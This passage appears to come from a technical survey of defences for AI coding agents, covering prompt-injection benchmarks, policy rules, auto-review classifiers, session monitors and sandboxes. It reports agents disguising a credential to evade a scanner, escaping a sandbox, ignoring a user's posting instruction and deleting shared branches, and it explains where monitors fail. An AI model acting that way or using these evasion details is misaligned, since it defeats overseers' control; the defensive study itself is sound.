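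A corrupted value, such as the account number for a payment, can still do damage. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels every value with its origin and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, and the interpreter checks the labels before a sensitive tool runs. For example, a label could restrict the contents of the credentials file to the company. An upload to an outside address would then fail even if the program had shortened or reformatted the contents first. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a related design, FIDES, which uses confidentiality labels to control where data may go and integrity labels to control which actions it may influence.

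The labels protect data only where the interpreter tracks it, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. The path a program takes can reveal a secret that the program never copies, and CaMeL doesn't always label these indirect traces. It also retries failed attempts in a loop outside the tracked program, so information can escape a little at a time. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, in a small programming language and used a proof checker to verify that its labels follow data through every program written in that language.

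### Safety results, lost work and delay

The designs have very different drawbacks. ASB, in the third row, is another injection-attack benchmark, with ten agent scenarios. In the last row, "before" means CaMeL with its two models but without its label checks.

| Design and test | Harm, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | Up to 79% of hazardous tasks carried out, then 0% | 58.6%, then 54.3% | About 1 ms per check |
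| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% of attacks succeeded, then 1.0% | Little change | No delay figure |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% of attacks succeeded, then 3.9% | Little change | No delay figure |
| CaMeL, original AgentDojo results | No successful attacks within its stated scope | 84%, then 77% | About 2.8 times the tokens |
| CaMeL, rerun on banking tasks | About 1% of attacks or fewer succeeded, then none | 67–71%, then 37.5% | No delay figure |

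Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on agents that write risky code and report that it caught over 90% of unsafe executions. In their detailed counts, however, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent planned to run, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent had not written the flaw that the test requested. People who inspected the 333 flagged programs let 58 run as harmless. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the test shows that AgentSpec can express useful rules, but not that a team would think of the right ones in advance.

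Progent's results are conservative in one respect, because Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. The initial policy, with no later updates, cut successful attacks to 2.5%, and careful human review cut them to zero. Progent also helped models that already resisted injection well. For Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer a travel agent towards a different but genuine hotel. A privilege policy can't stop such attacks, because they use only calls that the task requires.

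The two CaMeL rows are harder to reconcile. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes the original results, in which the defence lowered the task completion rate by 7 percentage points. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, turning on the label checks roughly halved the number of tasks completed with both models they tried. The rerun used different models and only 16 tasks, each attempted three times, so its margins of error are wide. Still, the effect of a strict policy on task completion clearly depends on the task. Three of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which a rule against acting on untrusted data forbids.

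In the rerun, with the label checks off and only the two-model split in place, attacks succeeded in 1 of 240 completed runs with one model and 4 of 382 with the other. The checks eliminated those few successes but also about half the useful work. That tradeoff looks poor on this benchmark, though it might be worthwhile against attackers who design their injections around the split.

Randori avoids most of the loss by letting the program explicitly endorse a piece of untrusted data, so that a reviewer can find each exception. It completed 65–75% of the banking tasks with its checks on, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels can show that an instruction came from the file, but not whether the instruction is genuine.

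All of these benchmarks use attacks prepared in advance. Narisetty and colleagues, at the company LaunchSafe, point out that twelve earlier defences, which relied on the model or on detectors, had mostly reported near-zero attack success on such tests. Attackers who adapted to them then got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. Narisetty's team ran a small adaptive test of Progent with a weak open model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-written attack aimed at the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks of their own, which raised the success rate only slightly. These results are encouraging, but nobody has yet attacked the rule-based systems with anything like the effort that broke the earlier defences.

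Evaluating a written rule takes almost no time. AgentSpec needed about 3 milliseconds to check a piece of code, in runs that lasted 25 seconds on average. Extra use of language models adds more overhead. Progent calls a model to draft and update its policies, and CaMeL nearly triples the number of tokens its agent uses, the units of text that models process and providers bill for.

Agents may still fail to complete tasks safely when most of their unsafe actions are blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and highlights one on agents that carry out customer transactions. The checks in that study blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. This single study still needs replication, but it is a good reason to measure safely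 completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

### The conditions behind the guarantee

Written rules are hard enforcement in Baracaldo's sense, but their guarantee depends on three conditions.

The first is complete mediation, which depends on where the operator installs the check. Progent can run as a proxy, a relay between an existing agent and its outside tools, so the operator doesn't have to change the agent's code. But Shi and colleagues warn that the proxy can't protect tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools never pass through it. Building Progent into the agent's code covers the built-in tools too.

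The policy also has to be correct. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Systems that track data depend on correct labels too. They usually treat the user's message as trusted, so text the user pasted from a stranger's email gets the wrong label.

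The agent must not be able to change the policy. If the rules are in the project folder and the agent may edit files there, one permitted edit can remove the rule that would have blocked the next call. The operator should keep the rules, the checking code and the log where the agent's account can't write. In practice the operating system has to enforce that restriction, so even harness rules depend partly on the infrastructure.

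### The text of a command and its effect

Rules work best on narrow tools. If a payment tool only sends a given amount to a given recipient, a rule about those two arguments controls the payment. Rules work less well on a tool that runs shell commands, because its argument is a program. Many different commands can have the same effect, and the program's own actions never appear as tool calls, as with the setup script described earlier.

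The pseudocode rule above avoids this problem by denying all shell commands, but that would also stop the agent from running the failing test the user wants fixed. If the operator adds a line that allows the test command, the test can open the credentials file without calling read_file, so the rule never applies.

Better analysis of a program's text helps up to a point. AgentSpec's rules for code inspect the source before it runs, for instance to find programs that fetch a page from an unapproved website and print it. Wang and colleagues call this a sufficient initial safeguard and say that tracing data through the program would make it more accurate. But what the program does may depend on files, settings or downloads that the harness hasn't inspected, so a rule that checks the text can at best predict the program's effects, and the operating system has to control them.

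### Flaws in the harness itself

A harness is a large and fairly new piece of software, and it can fail before any rule applies. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic. In three of them, code ran before the user had consented to anything.

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. In one case, however, it had already processed the folder's settings during startup, and those settings could include commands to run automatically. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project just to review it could have run the stranger's code before the question appeared. The failure was in the harness, and the model's training made no difference because the code could run without any request from the model. Anthropic changed Claude Code to read a project's settings only after the user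 accepts the trust prompt.

In this case, the check ran after the action it should have governed. Complete mediation depends on when a check runs as well as which routes it covers. Anthropic advises developers to treat a newly opened project like a request from the internet. It also says that, across its products, the components it built itself failed more often than long-established ones.

A fault in the harness can also weaken the sandbox beneath it. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

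### Who writes the rules

Several parties usually have an interest in what an agent is allowed to do. A company may want to protect its customer data, a developer may want to restrict a dangerous tool, and a user may want to keep some folders private. Progent lets each of them write standing rules and ranks the rules by authority, so that neither a lower-ranking rule nor the policy for a single task can permit what a higher-ranking rule forbids. However, the higher-ranking rule isn't necessarily the one the agent should follow. Baracaldo gives the example of an agent with one policy that bars it from sending email and another that requires it to alert an emergency contact.

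Writing rules by hand is slow, so developers increasingly ask a model to draft them. Wang and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o1. Its rules caught 87% of risky code in cases it hadn't seen. Its rules for a simulated self-driving car prevented five of eight traffic violations, whereas the hand-written rules prevented all eight. Some of the model's rules were too narrow, protecting only the files in the examples and missing similar ones. Another was too broad and banned a household robot from pouring anything, so it could no longer water a plant.

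A rule can also be valid code and still mean the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 25–34% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That language is harder to write than a list of permitted tools, so such errors are probably less common in simple policies. Still, passing a syntax check is little evidence that a rule does what its author intended.

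Progent's results are stronger evidence for model-drafted policies. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell below 5% with every model Shi and colleagues used to draft policies. It probably helps that the model drafts the first policy before reading any outside content, and that the solver prevents later drafts from quietly adding permissions.

Both protections depend on the user's request being trustworthy. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, it wasn't. A policy drafted from the employee's prompt might well have permitted the upload, but a standing rule against reading the credentials file could have prevented it. Models are therefore better suited to drafting narrow permissions for each task, while people write and test a short list of prohibitions that no task can override.

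## Human approval, classifiers and monitors in the harness

Many tool calls are neither clearly forbidden nor clearly safe. Deleting a branch (a separate line of work in a code project) may be what the user wanted or may destroy a colleague's work, and no short rule separates the two cases. The harness can leave the decision to a person, to a classifier that judges the call, or to a monitor that follows the whole session.

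### Asking the user

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before letting it write a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because most Claude Code users are developers, who can usually tell what a command will do. Within weeks it noticed approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt when they face many. Users accepted about 93% of permission prompts.

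That figure doesn't prove that users were careless, because an attentive user would also have accepted 93% of the requests if 93% were harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence. It reports that users accepted 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything.

The same article describes a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated substitute for the prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

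The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than most developers, and Anthropic published the study to support a change in its product. The drop over a session is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, 13.6% is too low for an operator to count routine prompts as a strong safeguard.

Prompts also lead people to switch them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

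Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Watching the agent and stepping in may well be a better use of their attention than answering a stream of approval prompts. But it requires someone who is watching and can recognise when the work is going wrong, so it doesn't suit an agent that runs overnight.

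### How auto mode judges an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the company tuned the feature mainly for honest mistakes and overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one internal incident, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. In another, an agent got a login error and began searching for other credentials.

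Written rules still run first, so an administrator's ban on a command holds whatever the classifier would have decided. Claude Code then allows file searches and other tools that can't change anything, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. The classifier checks most of what remains, including shell commands, web requests, file operations outside that folder, and requests to launch subagents, which take on part of the work.

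A user's permissions could let commands skip this review, so auto mode suspends the broadest ones, such as permission to run any Python program, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run the project's tests. Anthropic warns that even a narrow permission can let a destructive argument through, and offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier.

In the original design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue that a deletion is harmless. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, where injected instructions usually arrive. In the earlier example of the doctored setup notes, the classifier would receive a call that uploads a credentials file and the user's request to fix a test. These are enough to show that the upload is unrelated to the request, even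 without the notes.

But the classifier can't check facts that appear only in tool results. If the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. When Anthropic left out both of these and the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Later versions add a few selected facts, such as whether an upload would go to a public repository.

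The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage reviews the same material and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the second seldom runs.

When the classifier blocks a call, the harness returns the reason to the agent and tells it to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over. If no user is present, the harness ends the run. Claude Code can also send actions to Anthropic's servers for review, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that the harness denies an action if the server returns no verdict on it. A fault in the check can therefore interrupt work, but it doesn't let an unreviewed action through.

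A specific request from the user can override many of the classifier's rules. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's history on the server, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Anthropic's phishing exercise exposed the weakness of relying on the user's wishes in this way. Anthropic has since added rules that no request can override, including one against sending code or secrets to outsiders. That rule should help in a similar case, although the classifier must still recognise that the upload breaks it.

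### How much the classifier catches

Anthropic's engineers tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The last column describes the classifier as users run it.

| Test set | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
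| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic's claim that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions comes from the set of 52 actions. Auto mode missed about nine of them (17%), so the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed.

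The second stage cuts false alarms about twentyfold but more than doubles the misses on real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then wrongly treated something as consent. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed set of changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the history of those changes. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

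In later tests, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used a sample of the successful ones to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The 7% isn't comparable with the earlier 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of action.

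Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without these checks, so auto mode had very little left to stop. The benefit of a separate reviewer was clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol. 19.03% of attacks succeeded when it had full access, compared with 5.83% when it used Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly after the test.

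Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Harmful actions are rare, so most of the actions that even a fairly accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the classifier catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. The 1% is an assumption. The classifier catches about 8 of the harmful actions, misses 2, and blocks about 100 harmless ones, so only about one block in 13 is correct.

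If a share h of all actions is harmful, and the classifier blocks a share c of the harmful actions and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of blocks that are correct is ch / (ch + f(1 − h)). With Anthropic's measured false-positive rate of 0.4%, the example gives about 40 false alarms, and about one block in six is correct. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, about one block in 50 is correct.

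If a person had to review every block, approval fatigue would return. Reviewers who learn that most alarms are false tend to dismiss real ones too, as some of Anthropic's did with warnings about faulty training environments. Auto mode avoids much of this problem by returning the block to the agent, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, and if errors are independent, a session with 100 harmless actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block. It would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach the limit of 20 blocks through false alarms alone.

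### Review at the sandbox boundary

Auto mode sorts actions by type to decide which ones need review. OpenAI's Auto-review uses the sandbox boundary instead. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval only to act outside it. A second agent, rather than the user, then decides whether to approve the action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that only the reviewer changes, while the sandbox and its limits stay the same.

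Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

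The reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. In OpenAI's tests it denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of injected actions that would have run an attacker's code, leaked a secret or uploaded data to an outsider. Including deletions and data tampering lowers the rate for injected actions to 90.2%, although the team considered most of the additional misses too minor to need blocking.

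Much of the protection comes from the sandbox, because the reviewer never judges what happens inside it. If the sandbox contains valuable files, the agent can damage them without requesting approval. Trębacz and colleagues also caution that testers sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it isn't a defence against a model that hides its aims, which could make a harmful request look routine.

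### Judging the whole session

The long-running OpenAI model described earlier showed how steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something forbidden. The model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to retrieve their private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential to get past it. The scanner checked the form of each action but not its purpose. According to OpenAI, the model had stated that purpose openly in the session, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

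Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on a much earlier instruction. In another case, OpenAI had told the same model to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's general instructions and published them on a public website. A monitor that received only the final upload couldn't have detected that it violated the Slack-only instruction.

In response, OpenAI added a trajectory monitor that checks the session as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the work and let it continue if the alarm was false.

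The replay test described earlier gives only limited evidence that this works. OpenAI published no catch rate, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier actions, partly because OpenAI couldn't recreate every environment exactly.

OpenAI also seems a little generous in describing the missed actions as low-severity. In one, the model logged in to its user's other machines without good reason and tried to reach other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop. It was partly luck that this did no damage, because the command timed out before it ran.

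### Ending a run and pausing in doubt

In August 2026, Anthropic added a real-time classifier to its model evaluations after Claude models had reached real systems during security tests. The classifier checks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

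Unlike auto mode, this classifier doesn't let the agent try again after a block. That makes sense because losing one evaluation run does little harm, while a model looking for security flaws could benefit from a second attempt.

Anthropic built a similar classifier for training environments and modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade monitoring. Penalising every flagged action could teach a model to behave better, but it could also teach the model to misbehave without being flagged, because both avoid the penalty equally well.

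OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own training and evaluations. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

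The rule makes a pause the default when nobody is sure, which counters the temptation to dismiss an awkward alert. But if the alert and the investigation each take the full 30 minutes, the process takes an hour, and OpenAI's long-running model found a way out of its sandbox in about that time. Containment therefore has to hold while people investigate.

OpenAI has extended monitoring to customers who use Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. ChatGPT and Codex may ask the user to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops. A company that builds on the API therefore has to design its software to handle tasks that end halfway.

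### Computing, delay and interruptions

Using a model to judge actions takes much more computing than checking them against a written rule. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely between workloads. Auto mode appears to add much less. Anthropic says it uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call, and the company stopped charging subscribers for them in August 2026. The two systems do different jobs, since OpenAI's inspects every token the model produces and auto mode reviews only selected calls.

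A check that can block an action also delays it, because the harness has to wait for the result. A user's standing permission approves a command immediately, while a classifier has to process part of the conversation first. A monitor that runs alongside the agent avoids the wait, but the agent may finish something harmful before the monitor reacts.

False alarms also stop useful work. OpenAI warns Astra's users that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones that don't seem related to security. OpenAI accepted a modest loss of recall (the share of real problems found) in a different kind of check, an automated code reviewer, because people bypass slow or noisy checks.

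Fewer prompts can also save time. Anthropic reports that employees who adopted auto mode at its business customers complete about 25% more proposed code changes. Auto mode isn't necessarily the cause, because they may already have been the heaviest users.

### A judge that resembles the agent

A classifier is usually a language model too, often from the same developer as the agent. Two models trained on similar data may misinterpret the same request in the same way. If the agent takes "clean up" as permission to delete, a similar classifier may well approve the deletion, so it adds less protection than its average accuracy suggests. In some of its misses, auto mode's classifier treated a vague request as consent. This is consistent with the two models sharing errors, but it doesn't prove that their similarity caused the misses.

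This problem can occur in current products. Claude Code's auto mode sends classifier requests to Claude Sonnet 5 by default, but Anthropic says that if that model isn't available, Claude Code usually uses the session's own model, so the agent and the classifier are the same model with different instructions. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents the agent from persuading it, but doesn't help if the classifier would have made the same mistake anyway.

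An operator could choose a judge from another developer, though it may still have been trained on much of the same text. A smaller or older model would cost less but might miss more. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both spotting risk and working out what the user wanted.

Even people and models miss some of the same things. In Anthropic's study, auto mode let through the dangerous command in 116 of the 1,053 sessions. The testers rejected it in only 6 of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. The numbers are small, but the result suggests that a person clicking through prompts catches little that a classifier misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

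## Containers, virtual machines and file boundaries

Written rules, classifiers and approval prompts act before a command starts. Once the command is running, only the operating system or a layer beneath it can limit what the command does.

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the disk, memory and network hardware. To open a file, a program must make a system call, a request that the kernel either carries out or refuses. Sandboxes differ mainly in what happens to these calls. The computer's own kernel may refuse some of them, an intermediate program may answer them instead, or the agent's programs may run on a separate kernel.

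### Restrictions on a single process

The lightest sandboxes run the agent's commands as ordinary processes on the user's computer, and the kernel blocks some of their requests. Seatbelt, built into macOS, applies a written policy to a process and everything that process starts. On Linux, developers combine several tools. Landlock limits which folders a process can read or write and which network ports it can use. Seccomp can block whole types of system calls. Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the file system, and the developer can leave out folders the process doesn't need.

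*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) shows how the Linux tools can work together. Before a command starts, the sandbox turns fixed rules, such as "write only in this folder", into Landlock rules. Seccomp then blocks dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. Some decisions depend on details that appear only while the program runs, such as the address of a server it tries to contact. For these, seccomp holds the call while a supervisor process outside the sandbox decides. The program could change its request between the check and the action, so for connections the supervisor copies the request, then checks and acts on the copy. Sandlock refuses any call that it can't check safely.

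A program in such a sandbox can still reach the permitted folders and destinations, and much of the host's kernel. It can escape if the policy allows too much or if the kernel has a flaw that a permitted call can trigger. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their claims and recommend a small virtual machine when potentially hostile customers share a computer.

These sandboxes slow an agent only slightly. On an ordinary workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command and didn't measurably slow a database. Its limits worked as intended in all ten of the developers' own checks, though ten checks are few for a security product. Zheng and colleagues found that ActPlane, which checks operations inside the kernel, slowed a replay of an agent's tool calls by 1.9% and a large software build by 6.5% with 32 rules loaded. No operation broke a rule in those runs, so the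 figures exclude the time needed to handle violations. A user would hardly notice either delay when the model takes 2 to 10 seconds for each turn.

The greater drawback is upkeep. Common programming tools ran unchanged under Sandlock, but only after the developers had given each tool access to its temporary folders. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

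### Containers on a shared kernel

A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a private file system, process list and network. A program inside can't open a file on the host computer unless the operator has mounted it (made it available inside the container). But all containers on a computer send their system calls to the same kernel, so, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out, a kernel bug that affects one affects them all. A program can escape through such a bug, or do damage without escaping if the operator has mounted too much.

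In Wang and Zheng's test, Docker, a widely used container system, took roughly a quarter of a second to run a trivial command, about 44 times as long as Sandlock. The database in the same study ran at about 76% of its normal speed. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so starting a new container for each would cause a noticeable delay. An operator can avoid most of that delay by keeping one container open for the whole session, but then anything one command leaves behind remains for the next. Someone also has to build and update the image, the bundle of files from which the container starts.

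*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) notes that on a Mac, container tools such as Docker Desktop run their containers inside a Linux virtual machine. A program that broke out of its container would therefore still be inside that virtual machine.

### gVisor's intermediate kernel

gVisor adds a program called the Sentry between the container and the host's kernel. When a program in the container asks to open a file, the Sentry handles the request in its own code. According to gVisor's introduction to its security, the Sentry runs as an ordinary program and makes only limited calls to the host. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* describes a second layer around it, made of Linux restrictions such as seccomp. An attacker would therefore usually have to defeat the Sentry and then the Linux restrictions.

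*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than a virtual machine's because gVisor depends on the host's operating system. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that an attacker doesn't need to escape the sandbox if the host offers a vulnerable service over the network.

The Sentry's imitation of a Linux kernel is incomplete, so some programs that work in an ordinary container fail under gVisor. When this happens on a software-engineering task, its developers look for causes such as missing system files, differences in file system behavior, and timing errors that gVisor's slower system calls make more likely.

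gVisor's *Production guide* says that gVisor slows work that relies heavily on storage or the network, but has little or no effect on the speed of work that mostly uses the processor. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system of healthcare agents, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20–40%. These delays hardly affected those agents because the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply. A coding agent that reads thousands of files during a build might slow down more.

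Anyone choosing gVisor should measure its performance on their own tasks because the published benchmarks are old. A user reported trouble matching them in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (2026), and Zach Koopmans of the gVisor project replied that they were about six years old and predated a much faster way of running gVisor.

### Virtual machines with their own kernel

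A virtual machine has its own kernel, which handles system calls from the programs inside it. The hypervisor gives the virtual machine simulated hardware, such as a disk and a network card. A program can take complete control of the virtual machine's kernel and still be confined. To reach the host, it must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or the simulated hardware, unless the operator has opened an easier route, such as a shared folder.

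A microVM simulates as little hardware as possible, so it has less code to attack and starts faster. *Tracekit Box* runs every job in its own microVM using Firecracker, software originally built for cloud services, and reports a boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. A full virtual machine usually takes longer to start, and virtual machines need more memory and processing than containers.

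| Method | What handles a program's system calls | What must fail before it gets out | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock (Landlock and seccomp) | Host's kernel, which refuses some | The policy or the host's kernel | About 6 ms |
| Bubblewrap | Host's kernel, with a restricted view of files | The policy or the host's kernel | About 30 ms |
| Docker container | Host's kernel | The container's settings or the host's kernel | About 300 ms |
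| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, then the Linux restrictions | About 200 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | The microVM's own kernel | The hypervisor or simulated hardware | About 100 ms |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, who measured only Sandlock and Docker themselves, so the other three are approximate. Judging by these times, a stronger boundary doesn't seem to require a slower start.

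Inconvenience may deter people from using sandboxes more than delay does. Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that 26 (38%) currently used a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never tried one. Of the 33 who had used one, 8 reported trouble with network connections, 8 disliked having to recreate their setup, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Of those who had never used one, 60% had never considered it. Prasakis recruited through his own contacts and university, and a third of the respondents work in security, so the share of all coding-agent users who use a sandbox could well be lower.

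Making a sandbox more convenient usually weakens its isolation slightly. SideKernel, the microVM sandbox that Prasakis built in response, automatically mounts the user's working folder and makes any network service started inside the sandbox available on the user's Mac. He accepts that the agent can destroy anything in that folder and offer a malicious service to the Mac. In the credentials example, the secret file is inside the project folder, so even a perfect virtual machine would let a script read it unless the operator had excluded it.

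### NVIDIA's required limits on files

The choice of folders thus matters as much as the choice of technology. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists the controls that the company's red team considers mandatory. They include limits on outbound connections and two limits on files.

An agent must not write outside its workspace, the folder it has for its task. Some files elsewhere run automatically, for example whenever the user opens a terminal. If an agent changes one, its code can run later outside the sandbox, with all the user's rights. Other files set where programs send data, so a small change could redirect confidential information to an attacker. An agent could also replace a familiar program with a malicious copy.

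The agent also must not change any agent configuration file, even inside the workspace. These files can contain hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at certain moments. They can also contain the commands that start MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools. Hooks and MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. Other configuration files hold standing instructions for the agent, so an attacker who alters one can influence every later session. If the file belongs to a shared project, the change can reach everyone who downloads the project.

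NVIDIA wants the operating system, rather than the harness, to enforce both limits. It also distinguishes limits a user may lift from limits nobody may lift during a session. A user can approve an unusual write outside the workspace, but not one to a file on the company's list of sensitive paths. The agent can't change agent configuration files even with approval, so the user must edit them by hand.

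NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but doesn't require it, which seems too lenient for computers that hold passwords. Blocking those reads prevents the agent from leaking the files even if a network rule is badly chosen.

Claude Code shows how hard the configuration rule is to follow completely. Anthropic offers a separate sandbox runtime that runs all of Claude Code inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap. It blocks writes to hooks and several other sensitive files at the top of the project. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, but on Linux it lists the files to block when the session starts, so it misses sensitive files in any project the agent creates later. Claude Code also needs to write to its own configuration folder to work. In its documentation, Anthropic therefore tells users to block the parts of that folder that could introduce new hooks or permissions, and to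 review what the agent could change after an unattended run.

### Anthropic's designs for three kinds of user

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation in each of its three main agent products, depending on where the agent works and what its users can judge.

When Claude runs code for a user of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, it does so in a gVisor container on the company's servers. The user's own computer is never at risk, so the container's main job is to protect Anthropic's systems and isolate customers from one another. The user doesn't need to understand the commands the agent runs. But the agent can't access files on the user's computer, and the container's files last for only one session. These limits are reasonable for analysing an uploaded spreadsheet but would make the agent a poor coding assistant.

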